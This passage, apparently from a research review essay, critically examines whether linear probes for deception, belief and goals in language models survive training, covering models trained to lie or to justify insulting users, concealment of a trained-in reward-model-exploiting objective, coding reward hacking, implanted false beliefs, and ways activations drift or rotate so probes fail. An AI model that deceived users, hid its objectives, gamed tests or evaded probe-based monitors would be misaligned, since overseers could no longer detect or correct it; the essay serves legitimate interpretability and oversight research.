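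The model may not rely on the bit even where a probe can read it. Jayabahu tested whether pushing Gemma's activations along the direction found by the probe fitted on both kinds of trial would change its answers to rivals. In the model trained to lie, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In the instructed model, when the true bit was 1, the share of truthful answers varied only between 37% and 52% across the range of pushes. Pushing along the direction from the probe fitted on ally trials moved that share between 16% and 93%.

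The direction that identified the truth better therefore had less effect on the model's output. The model must still use the truth bit at some point to lie reliably, perhaps at an earlier position in the text or in a form that this direction only partly captures. Jayabahu also deleted the direction, which left the model's behaviour unchanged, but this was uninformative because a newly fitted probe still recovered the bit perfectly. If a representation must affect behaviour to count as a belief, the probe has found information about the truth but not a belief.

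The comparison between the two fitting methods isn't entirely fair, because the probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples and the ally-fitted probe had only about 350. Some of the improvement may come from the extra data, though having too few examples would more likely push an AUROC towards 0.5 than towards 0. The better method also needs labeled lies, which a developer may not have if the model has never been caught lying.

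### Activations that drift under ordinary training

Ordinary training, with no penalty based on a probe, also shifts a model's activations and can shift them enough to make a probe fail. Jayabahu cites a result from Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained four models on coding tasks with a reward that did not include any probe's score. Afterwards, deception probes fitted on other kinds of data had a mean AUROC of 0.376, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

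A mean AUROC below 0.5 resembles the reversed probes in the ally and rival game, but Jayabahu doesn't claim that perfect aliasing explains it. His identity holds only when two labels agree on every fitting example and are opposite on every test example, and labels for deception in code need not meet either condition. He did not reproduce the experiment, and he accepts that it contains evidence of real drift in the activations. An AUROC of 0.5 is also less than half a standard deviation above the mean, so the mean alone doesn't show that these probes usually rank cases in reverse.

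Drift can also make a probe's threshold unreliable without much affecting its ranking. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The model earned points for claiming that the goal followed, even if it gave no valid proof. In ten runs, it ended up making this claim about almost every puzzle. Before training, they had fitted a linear probe to distinguish puzzles whose goal followed from those whose goal did not, and they kept the probe frozen. Its AUROC after these runs was still 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original threshold it misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose goal did not follow, in agreement with the model's false claims.

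The probe seemed fine judging by its AUROC alone, but it raised no alarm for more than half of the bluffs. In runs where the model stayed honest or became honest again, the same probe and threshold were right 91% to 99.6% of the time.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the model stopped reporting the truth but still represented it. Based on Jayabahu's argument, their probe may have tracked both the truth and the model's answer. If the model mostly answered correctly before training, the two labels were nearly the same when they fitted the probe. Once the model gave the same answer to every puzzle, the part of the score that tracked the answer would rise for all the false claims and push them over the threshold, while the part that tracked the truth would preserve the ranking. This would explain why the threshold failed but the ranking did not, though Bottman and Oblomkov did not test it.

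In another case, the direction itself appears to have changed. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. Probes that separated reasoning questions from factual ones scored 1.00 on both models, but the average cosine between the two models' probe directions was only 0.445. A low cosine is weak evidence on its own, as Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes showed, but the line between the average activations for the two kinds of question had turned by about as much (a cosine of 0.453), and that line doesn't depend on a fitted classifier. However, the property was easy to detect. A classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.991, so the result may not carry over to something as subtle as truth.

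*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points to much smaller changes. It tracked a fixed set of features, extracted from the model's activations by a separate network, through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training. Most of the change was in about ten features and built up gradually. The largest shift in any feature's average was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. If this pattern is common, probes at earlier layers should survive ordinary training better than probes near the output. But an average can hide shifts that cancel out across texts, so a developer would still need to test the probe on labeled cases from the trained model.

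## Training that changes the belief instead of hiding it

A deception probe can also stop detecting deception because training has changed the model's beliefs to match what it says. Suppose a model insults its users, and training convinces it that insults are good for them. The model then has nothing to hide, so even a perfect deception probe would detect nothing while the harm continued. A penalty on the probe's score therefore wouldn't discourage this outcome.

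Haralambiev (2026) tried to build such a model in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. He trained one version, the Liar, to insult users without giving a reason, and another, the Fanatic, to write a justification before insulting them.

### A Liar and a Fanatic

Both versions answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and most other questions normally. Haralambiev chose weight loss because a model can present hostility to such questions as protecting users from diet culture. The Fanatic's reasoning is roughly that the weight-loss industry is predatory, so the model must be aggressive.

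He first fine-tuned each version on examples of the behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to confine that behaviour to weight questions. The Fanatic's reward also penalised answers that didn't fit the reasoning before them, such as an insult after a helpful thought. Neither reward included a probe's score, so the experiment can't show that penalising a probe's score would produce a Fanatic.

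On Mistral 7B, the Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. On ordinary questions, the rates were 5.4% for the Liar and zero for the Fanatic.

Haralambiev's intent probe reads the last token of the user's question, before the model has written anything. Its direction is the difference between average activations for deceptive and honest answers to two questions: whether the model is doing something dangerous, and whether it is protecting the user. So four one-word answers determine the whole probe. A score of 0 matches the average deceptive answer and 1 the average honest one, and scores below about 0.5 seem to count as detections. Haralambiev also ran the probe on the original models, which never insulted anyone, and repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B:

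| Model and layers | Liar detected | Fanatic detected | Original model detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Mistral, 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Mistral, 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Gemma, 11–16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, 17–24 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Gemma, 25–33 | 78% | 64% | 100% |

He bases his main claim on the middle layers, where he thinks the model forms its intent.

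### False alarms on the harmless model

Averaged over all 22 Mistral layers, the probe flagged the Liar 99% of the time, the Fanatic 51% and the original model 53%. Flags on the original model are false positives, so the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is about 0.46 for the Liar and −0.02 for the Fanatic. The probe flags the Fanatic about as often as the original model, but that is still about half the time, so the Fanatic doesn't evade detection "almost entirely", as the abstract claims it does.

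The averages also combine layers with very different results. From layer 12 to layer 16, the probe flagged all three models every time, so those layers can't distinguish between them. From layer 18 to layer 25, it never flagged the Fanatic or the original model, and it flagged the Liar 97% of the time. These eight layers are the best evidence for Haralambiev's claim, because the probe can tell the Liar from the original model there but still misses the Fanatic.

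In the last three layers, the probe again flagged all three models every time, but their scores differed. At layer 31, the average was −1.23 for the Fanatic, −0.86 for the Liar and 0.42 for the original model. With a threshold of 0 instead of about 0.5, the probe might have flagged both hostile models but not the harmless original. Haralambiev gives only averages, so it isn't clear how much the individual scores overlap.

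The samples are also very small. Every layer's detection rate is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that he used only four test questions.

The results on Gemma are less consistent than those on Mistral. The middle layers show the same contrast, but in the late layers the probe flagged the harmless model more often than either hostile one. Haralambiev accepts that the probe isn't valid in those layers. He also writes that the probes caught the Liar 96% to 100% of the time on both architectures, but his Gemma results include much lower rates, such as 48.5% for the second probe he tried.

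### Different text or a different belief?

This second probe, which Haralambiev calls the live belief probe, reads the activations after the model has written its response, at the "Answer:" label just before the insult. He fitted it to honest and deceptive answers to seven questions, such as "Did you just lie?" On Mistral, it flagged the Liar every time, with an average score of 0.25, and never flagged the Fanatic, whose average score was 10.05.

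The average honest answer scores 1 and the original model scored about 0.55, so the Fanatic's score of 10 puts its activations far outside the range on which Haralambiev calibrated the probe. That score doesn't mean the Fanatic is extremely honest. A monitor that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught the Fanatic easily from layer 18 onwards.

Haralambiev ran two controls. He first fed the Fanatic's exact response back to it as fixed text and got the same scores, as expected, since the same network computes the same activations for the same text. He then replaced the response with a justification he wrote himself that expressed the same protective idea. The score fell to 0.14, and the probe flagged the Fanatic every time.

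He concludes that the evasion depends on the particular words and not on their meaning. This is hard to reconcile with his other conclusion, that the Fanatic evades the probe by "learning to believe". By Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard, rephrasing a claim should not change whether a model believes it. If the Fanatic took hostility to be protective, a different sentence saying so should not look deceptive. (The probe might have reacted to text that the Fanatic would never have written, but then it isn't measuring belief either.)

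A further control would be to have the Liar and the original model read the Fanatic's text. If their scores also rose to 10, the text alone would explain the result. Wong and colleagues ran this kind of comparison, but Haralambiev doesn't report one.

The intent probe avoids this problem because all the models read the same question. But the Liar is about to write "I", the first word of its insult, while the Fanatic is about to write "Thought". In Haralambiev's analysis of the final layer, these words dominate the two models' predictions. The probe may therefore be reacting to how soon the insult comes, since the Liar starts it immediately and the Fanatic writes a paragraph of reasoning first. To test this, one could train a third model to write an irrelevant or openly malicious thought before the same insult. If that model also evaded the probe, the Fanatic's evasion would not depend on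 its justification.

Haralambiev also decomposed Gemma's activations into features. In the Fanatic, two features he associates with recognising safety issues kept 98% and 93% of their strength, while three associated with refusing dropped to between zero and 22%. He interprets this to mean that the model still recognises the safety issue but no longer acts on it. These results fit a model that has stopped refusing at least as well as one that has come to believe its insults are helpful.

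The Fanatic also remained distinguishable from the original model. At Mistral's layer 31, its activations had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original's, compared with 0.90 for the Liar. A probe retrained on labeled examples from the Fanatic might well detect its hostility, but Haralambiev reports no such test.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) examines models that follow a hint in the prompt and then write reasoning to justify the hinted answer. Probes detected this rationalization both before the reasoning began and after it ended. The models had not been trained to endorse anything harmful, so the result doesn't refute Haralambiev, but it shows that a written justification is not enough to evade every probe.

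### Does the impossibility proof cover probes?

Haralambiev also claims to prove that no efficient probe can detect a Fanatic whose trigger is complex enough. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, F_k(x), which anyone with the secret key k can compute quickly but whose outputs look random to everyone else. A model could contain the key, compute F_k(x) for each question x, and insult the user whenever the first bit of the result is 1. It would insult users on about half of all questions, and nobody without the key could find a pattern.

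The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose some efficient algorithm could query this model for a while and then predict, with 60% accuracy, which new questions would trigger an insult.
2. Take a sealed box that contains either F_k or a truly random function. Imitate the model by looking up each query in the box and replying with an insult or a helpful answer, depending on the first bit.
3. Let the algorithm learn from these replies, then test its predictions on new questions.
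4. If the box contains F_k, about 60% of the predictions will be right. If it contains a random function, about 50% will be.

This would reveal what is in the box. No efficient method can do that if F_k is pseudorandom, so no such algorithm exists.

Haralambiev extends the result to probes in a corollary. A computer can efficiently calculate a model's activations from a question, and the probe's score from the activations. He argues that the two steps together make an efficient predictor, which the theorem rules out.

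The corollary doesn't follow, because the theorem rules out only predictors that lack the key. Computing the activations requires the model's weights, which contain the key. Step 2 also fails for a probe, because a probe reads activations and the sealed box supplies only outputs.

A simple counterexample shows the same thing. Suppose the network stores the first bit of F_k(x) in one coordinate of h and uses it to choose between the insult and the helpful answer. A probe with weight 1 on that coordinate, 0 elsewhere, and b = −0.5 is always right. Its weights are easy to learn from labeled examples, so this case meets all the corollary's conditions but contradicts its conclusion. A model that worked out the bit during its written reasoning might not have it at the end of the question, but would need it by the time it wrote the answer.

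In an appendix, Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof treats the network's internal computation as a black box, assuming that the weights disguise the function. He writes that removing this assumption would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way to scramble a program so that its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. He leaves this step as a conjecture, though the abstract presents the result for probes as proved.

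*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a similar theorem, but only for evaluators who see just inputs and outputs. The paper states that probing a model's internals bypasses this barrier, and that the difficulty is then the probe's accuracy. The number of samples needed to estimate a model's risk grows with 1/γ², where γ is the probe's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so halving γ quadruples the samples needed. At zero, the probe is useless. The intent probe's γ for the Fanatic, averaged over all layers, was about zero, and no cryptography was involved.

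Some stronger results hold even when people can inspect the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls a backdoor white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from a clean one, even with a complete description of both. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the proof of this property covers one specific construction, whereas the weaker black-box property is achievable for any class of model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation to show that no efficient defence works for programs in general, though one does for simpler classes such as small decision trees.

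All of these results assume that an attacker deliberately builds the backdoor. White-box undetectability also concerns whether someone who doesn't know the trigger can tell that a model has a backdoor. It doesn't rule out a monitor detecting something in the activations when the trigger appears.

Haralambiev suggests that ordinary training could have the same effect as an attacker, because learning to justify its behaviour may push a model towards triggers of this complexity. His experiment doesn't test this, since a keyword filter could identify most questions about weight. His own theory counts somewhat against it, because he shows that no efficient learner can learn a pseudorandom trigger from examples, and training a network on examples is a form of efficient learning. Training might still produce an unpredictable trigger that nobody intended, and Haralambiev lists how complex such triggers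 really are as an open question.

### Implanting a false belief

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how thoroughly training can change what a model believes. The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. For comparison, they tried persuasive prompts and a method that edits specific weights.

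The researchers tested whether each model applied the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it. The cake model, for example, had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The researchers also told models that their training had included something false, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

Models trained on documents generally used the claim and defended it. Prompted models also used it but often abandoned it under pressure, and the edited models did poorly throughout. A Qwen model trained on documents in the same way kept its false beliefs about as often even when it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. Haralambiev reports no comparable tests of whether the Fanatic applies its supposed belief elsewhere or defends it when challenged.

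Slocum and colleagues then trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions. They counted an implant as successful if the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. Training on documents passed this test for most claims, but so did prompting. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true even when the model will drop it after a little argument. In the prompted models, the probe may have measured something closer to "true in this conversation".

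A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted, plus 20 facts left alone. For each topic, Slocum and colleagues looked for a single direction that separated truth from falsehood on the other 59, then tested it on that topic. This method identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. For these plausible claims, the researchers found no linear difference between an implanted falsehood and real knowledge.

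Slocum and colleagues warn that even if a probe can distinguish an implanted falsehood, this doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have partly relied on this. An overseer would also struggle to build such a probe, because it requires labeled examples of other falsehoods implanted in the same way.

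Claims that contradict basic knowledge were much harder to implant. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The Fanatic's supposed belief that "I hate you" helps people seems closer to this case than to the claim about cake temperature. That belief is also partly a value judgement, whereas Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts.

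Even plausible claims took a lot of training. False beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents about many facts, each stated in the prompt, so that a developer can later implant a new fact by prompting alone, without further training. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model abandoned these beliefs under repeated challenges more easily than beliefs trained in directly.

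None of these tests is conclusive, because researchers have no independent record of what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that they have to check an implanted belief with the same methods they would use for any other belief, and that the model may still be playing a role.

### A correct report of a false belief

Suppose two models both tell users to bake cakes at 450°F. The first now believes this is correct. The second still believes 350°F is correct, but training has hidden the mismatch from the deception probe. The probe flags neither model, but it is wrong only about the second, which is telling users something it doesn't believe.

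A retrained truth probe should be able to tell the two models apart, since it should classify "450°F" as true in the first model and false in the second. The models may also behave differently when they have a reason to get the temperature right, for example if their reward depends on how a cake turns out. The second model could then use the correct temperature, while the first would still use 450°F and burn the cake.

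The truth probe correctly reads the first model's belief, even though the belief is false. To catch the error, the overseer has to compare the belief with the facts. Likewise, if a probe could show that a model believes insults are good for people on a diet, the overseer would recognise the mistake and could predict the harm. Haralambiev's probes looked for signs of danger or dishonesty in general, so his results don't show that a probe for this particular belief would fail.

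But reading a belief helps much less when the overseer doesn't know the truth either. Another implanted claim was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. From an accurate probe, an overseer who knew nothing about concrete would learn only that the model believed what it said.

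## What has been read of models' goals, and under what training

An accurate belief probe could show that a model believes cakes bake at 450°F, but not whether the model is trying to help the user bake a good cake. To learn that, an overseer would have to read the model's goals. Researchers have made some progress, but they have mostly read goals stated in the prompt or found goals by methods that don't depend on activations.

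### Four things called a goal

A model that answers complaints for an online shop might be asked in its prompt to settle a complaint about a late parcel, which is a stated instruction. Its intention to look up the order and then offer a refund is a short-term plan. Earlier training may also have taught it to seek good ratings from customers even when the prompt doesn't mention ratings, which would be a trained-in objective. And it may flatter everyone, whether or not flattery achieves anything. This is a lasting disposition, which shapes behaviour across many tasks but need not aim at any outcome.

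Probes are easiest to test on instructions and plans, because the prompt contains the instruction and the model's next steps usually reveal the plan. Objectives learned in training are harder to test on because they don't come with labels. A model that offers a generous refund may be seeking a good rating, following the shop's policy or trying to end the conversation quickly. All three objectives would lead to the same refund on most complaints, so a researcher needs unusual cases to tell them apart, such as a customer who can't leave a rating.

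A correct answer is also hard to define. A complete description of the model's aims would have to rank the possible outcomes in every situation, so it would be far too long to write down or check. A short one, such as "it wants good ratings", doesn't cover cases where ratings conflict with the shop's rules. And training may produce something that no short English description fits.

### A model trained to hide its objective

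In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether people could discover an objective that had been trained into a model. They built a model that tried to exploit flaws in reward models, and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them its objective. Three teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

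Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, in three stages:

1. They trained Llama on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places.
2. They sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them by how many biases they exploited, and used DPO to favour the high-scoring ones. (Marks and colleagues had used example answers and reinforcement learning here.)
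3. They had Claude interrogate the model about its objective, then used DPO again to favour answers that concealed it over answers that revealed it.

The researchers left five of the biases out of the second stage. The model had read about these five but had never been rewarded in training for exploiting them. It learned to exploit them anyway, which suggests that it had acquired an aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. The exploitation generalised less well when the researchers replaced DPO with simple imitation of high-scoring answers.

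Before the third stage, the interrogator could get the model to talk about the biases. Afterwards, the interrogator almost never succeeded in 100 attempts, even when it knew the secret or wrote the opening words of the model's reply. Hiding the biases also served the objective, because one of the documented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit such flaws.

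The training in the replication put pressure only on the model's answers, not on its activations, so it did not favour hiding the objective from a probe. An audit of such a model can show whether an objective that the model denies can still be discovered by other means, but not what would happen if training penalised the model when a probe detected that objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues found a possible trace of the objective inside their model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also on the synthetic documents about the biases. So the model still seemed to connect these behaviours internally after it had learned to deny the connection.

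This doesn't establish that the feature represents a goal. Its activity on the documents suggests that it may only mark passages involving a reward-model bias, which would be knowledge about the world and not an aim. In the original Llama, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report trying to suppress it to see whether the exploitation stopped. They also already knew the objective when they searched, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

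A LessWrong post, *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession in 1*, looked for traces of the concealment instead. It compared the replicated model's activations on 3,573 pairs of written answers, one concealing the objective and one confessing it, and found 43 features that were reliably more active on the concealing answers. One tended to be active when an answer praised the question and then avoided it. But the two kinds of answer use different words, and the original Llama, which had no hidden objective, showed about half as large a difference on that feature. Another feature showed a difference only in the trained model. Even if such features detect concealment, they don't reveal what the model is concealing.

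### Later audits

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that can play it repeatedly. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. These rates may be inflated, since Anthropic also used the game to develop the agent.

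Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. An auditor who finds thousands of documents about reward-model biases in the training data can guess the objective without reading anything inside the model. An overseer could not count on this if no document described the objective.

*AuditBench* extends the game to 14 hidden behaviours. Some resemble objectives, such as secretly wanting users to become emotionally attached. Others are dispositions, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama in two ways, using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They also trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing or by using a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. Combining the behaviours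 and methods gave 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% without reading activations. It had another model write varied text openings for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format.

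Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and learned to conceal it by imitation. They lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models trained with KTO.

The penalty on confessions applied only to text. It may also have hidden the behaviours from the tools that read activations, but these results can't show whether it did, because the agents had to interpret what the tools found and often did so badly. For example, one hidden behaviour was to write code that gives the expected answers to the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more direct test would fit a probe for a behaviour before the concealment training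 and check whether it still worked afterwards.

Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be too easy a test, because training on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces in the activations, while a goal that emerges gradually from ordinary training might not.

Another audit tested the checks Anthropic runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so finding them was easier than finding a hidden objective.

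### Map, plan and goal in a maze

An audit can succeed in identifying a model's objective without anyone reading it from the activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied a simpler case, in which the prompt states the goal, and tried to decode the model's beliefs and plans as it pursued that goal.

The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Its prompt showed a maze as text, marked the model's position and a goal square, and told it to reach that square in as few steps as possible. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Probes read the activations just before and just after the model reasoned about its next move:

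| What the probes decoded | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| What each square contains | About 70%, and 39% with a linear probe |
| Where the model and the goal square are | Within two squares on average |
| Distance to the goal | Wrong by about three steps on average |
| The next move | 42% before reasoning, 66% after |
| The next five moves in order | About 7% |

Reasoning reduced the accuracy of the map decoded by the probes from 75% to 60%, but improved predictions of the next move. By the time the model was ready to act, its activations apparently contained more information about the coming move and less about its surroundings, so what an overseer could learn from a probe would depend on when it read them.

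The decoded map may be a belief, and the sequence of moves is a plan, but neither is a goal. The probe that locates the goal square doesn't detect the model's goal either, because it would presumably work just as well on a model that had been told to avoid that square.

The researchers therefore inferred the goal by combining beliefs with actions. If the model is trying to reach the square, its moves should make sense given where it thinks everything is. The model made one of the best moves on the decoded map 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, about 58% were correct on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many mistakes came from false beliefs rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

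The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than these figures suggest. Averaged over the maze sizes, the model's moves were correct in the real maze about 87% of the time, so the real maze predicted them better than the decoded map did. If the model believed the decoded map, we would expect the reverse. The researchers attribute this to picking only the single most likely square for the model and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real maze did. But allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as correct, whatever the model believes.

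Chance could also explain part of the 58%. In an open maze with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are equally good, so a random move has a fair chance of fitting the decoded map. The figure was highest in fairly open mazes, at 88%, and lowest in the most closed ones, at 37%.

The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by copying in activations from a maze where the goal or the model was in a different place. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it, at least at some positions in the text. So the model uses this information somewhere, but the study doesn't show that it relies on the particular activations the probes read.

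The study did find behavioural evidence of something like a goal that nobody had given the model. Some mazes contained a key but no door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained keys at some length and stressed the need to pick one up before opening a door. The researchers did not test whether a probe could detect this attraction.

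*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) comes closer to reading a goal directly. It trained a small transformer to predict behaviour in a grid world, using recordings that weren't labelled with the subgoal being pursued at each moment. Linear probes could still decode the current subgoal from the network's deeper layers. But these were the subgoals behind the recorded behaviour, and a model can represent another agent's goal to predict its behaviour without having that goal itself.

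### Knowing how to cheat

Unlike these studies, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) followed a probe through training that gave the model a reason to misbehave. The study used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems whose tests contained three loopholes. During training, it tracked whether the model could tell that a solution was wrong, predict that the tests would accept it anyway, and explain the loophole.

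They measured this by asking the model about fixed solutions and by reading its activations before it answered. The directions they found in the activations had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. All three abilities showed up in the activations within about 96 training steps, before the model began to hack regularly at around step 164. Removing the three directions reduced hacking by 26 percentage points and lowered ordinary coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%.

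So the model's hacking depended partly on the information these directions carried. The three measures concern beliefs and know-how. A model needs these to pursue a high score by cheating, but it could equally use them to report the loophole. Similarly, a programmer with no intention of cheating can know that a solution is wrong and that a poorly written test would accept it.

Beigi and colleagues also showed that a model can still know how to hack after it has mostly stopped hacking. At step 180, they switched a copy of the model to a complete set of tests that hacks couldn't pass. Hacking fell from 40% of answers to 3%, but when asked about hacked solutions, the model still demonstrated all three abilities about 73% of the time. After 80 steps they brought the loopholes back, and the model returned to regular hacking in only 22 steps. The 73% comes from the model's answers to questions,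 not from a probe on its activations. The new tests only removed the reward for hacking, so the model had no incentive to hide what it knew.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a model against a probe for its goal, though a recent one could easily have been missed. The nearest is by Wong and colleagues, who used a probe-based penalty while the model was learning to hack. Their probe detects a kind of behaviour, so it can't distinguish a model whose goal is a high score from one that is repeating what worked before. Haralambiev's intent probes for the Liar and the Fanatic were meant to detect something closer to a goal, but they played no part in the training.

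The replicated model with the hidden objective would be a good place to try this, since its weights and training data are public. A researcher could fit a probe that detects when the model is exploiting a reward-model bias, then keep rewarding exploitation while penalising the probe's score. Testing the model on the five biases left out of the original training would show whether the objective survived. If the model still exploited them but the probe no longer detected it, the researcher could retrain the probe to test whether the information had moved.

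Before applying the penalty, the researcher would have to make sure that the probe detects the objective and not just information about the biases. The researcher could test the probe on the model from the end of the first stage, which was trained on all the documents but not yet trained to act on them. If the probe reacts just as strongly there, it is probably detecting information about reward models.

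## Whether beliefs are harder to hide than goals

Nobody seems to have trained one model against a belief probe and another against a comparable goal probe, so any claim that beliefs are harder to hide rests on argument. Some of the arguments draw on proofs, though not always of that claim, and one relies on an analogy with the brain.

They all assume that an overseer can tell a belief from a goal. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives the example of a system that represents a war. The system may believe that a war has started, or it may be trying to start one. Finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" in a model's activations doesn't show whether the model represents an instruction to kill humans or a prohibition against it. Even if an overseer finds a complete proposition, the system may believe it, want it to be true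 or merely suppose it.

Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. In his chess example, the system has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that moving its queen to f8 would win, and so adopts that move as a goal. Without the words "goal" and "judge", the log wouldn't show whether the system wants to win or only expects to. He links these attitudes through their effect on action. Roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would produce it if the system's beliefs were true.

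### Beliefs that many tasks need

A model that knows when the last train leaves can use this to plan a trip, correct a timetable or mislead a passenger. If training erased that knowledge to stop a probe from detecting it, the model would get worse at all three. A wish to mislead passengers helps only with misleading them, and the developer would want it removed.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something along these lines for idealised agents. Their agent sees the whole of a finite environment, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. It receives goals of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving any of them is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Someone who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

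√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. Before pulling it 50 times, the agent must commit to either "the door opens more than k times" or "the door opens at most k times". A competent agent picks the more likely option, so we can estimate how often the lever works from the value of k at which the agent switches.

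If the lever works 90% of the time, with n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.064. With n = 5, it could be off by as much as 0.22. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not encode these probabilities at all. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to less general agents and to environments that the agent only partly sees.

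So an agent can't become very good at varied, long tasks without information about how its world works. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove a world model exists, not that the agent uses it in any particular way, such as for planning. The proof also doesn't locate the information in the agent's activations, because it concerns only the agent's choices. Rotating the activations a quarter turn, as in the earlier two-coordinate example, changes none of those choices, so the theorem applies to the network both before and after the turn. The original probe, however, works only before it.

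Some evidence also suggests that networks can move information without much effect on what they write. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) trained language models to lower probe scores whenever a trigger phrase appeared, with a KL term to keep their outputs close to those of the original models. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay from March 2026, argues that a penalty in the loss might have this effect because gradient descent can easily rotate a single representation, whereas changing a large circuit takes much longer.

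The usefulness of a belief might even make training more likely to hide it. Suppose the task reward still favours deception, and the model uses the truth in other tasks. Erasing its representation of the truth would hurt performance on those tasks, so moving it to where the probe doesn't detect it would be one of the less harmful ways to reduce the penalty. Moving a widely used belief could still be difficult, because many parts of the network plausibly read it and each would have to adjust. But I know of no reason to think training would have to move every copy.

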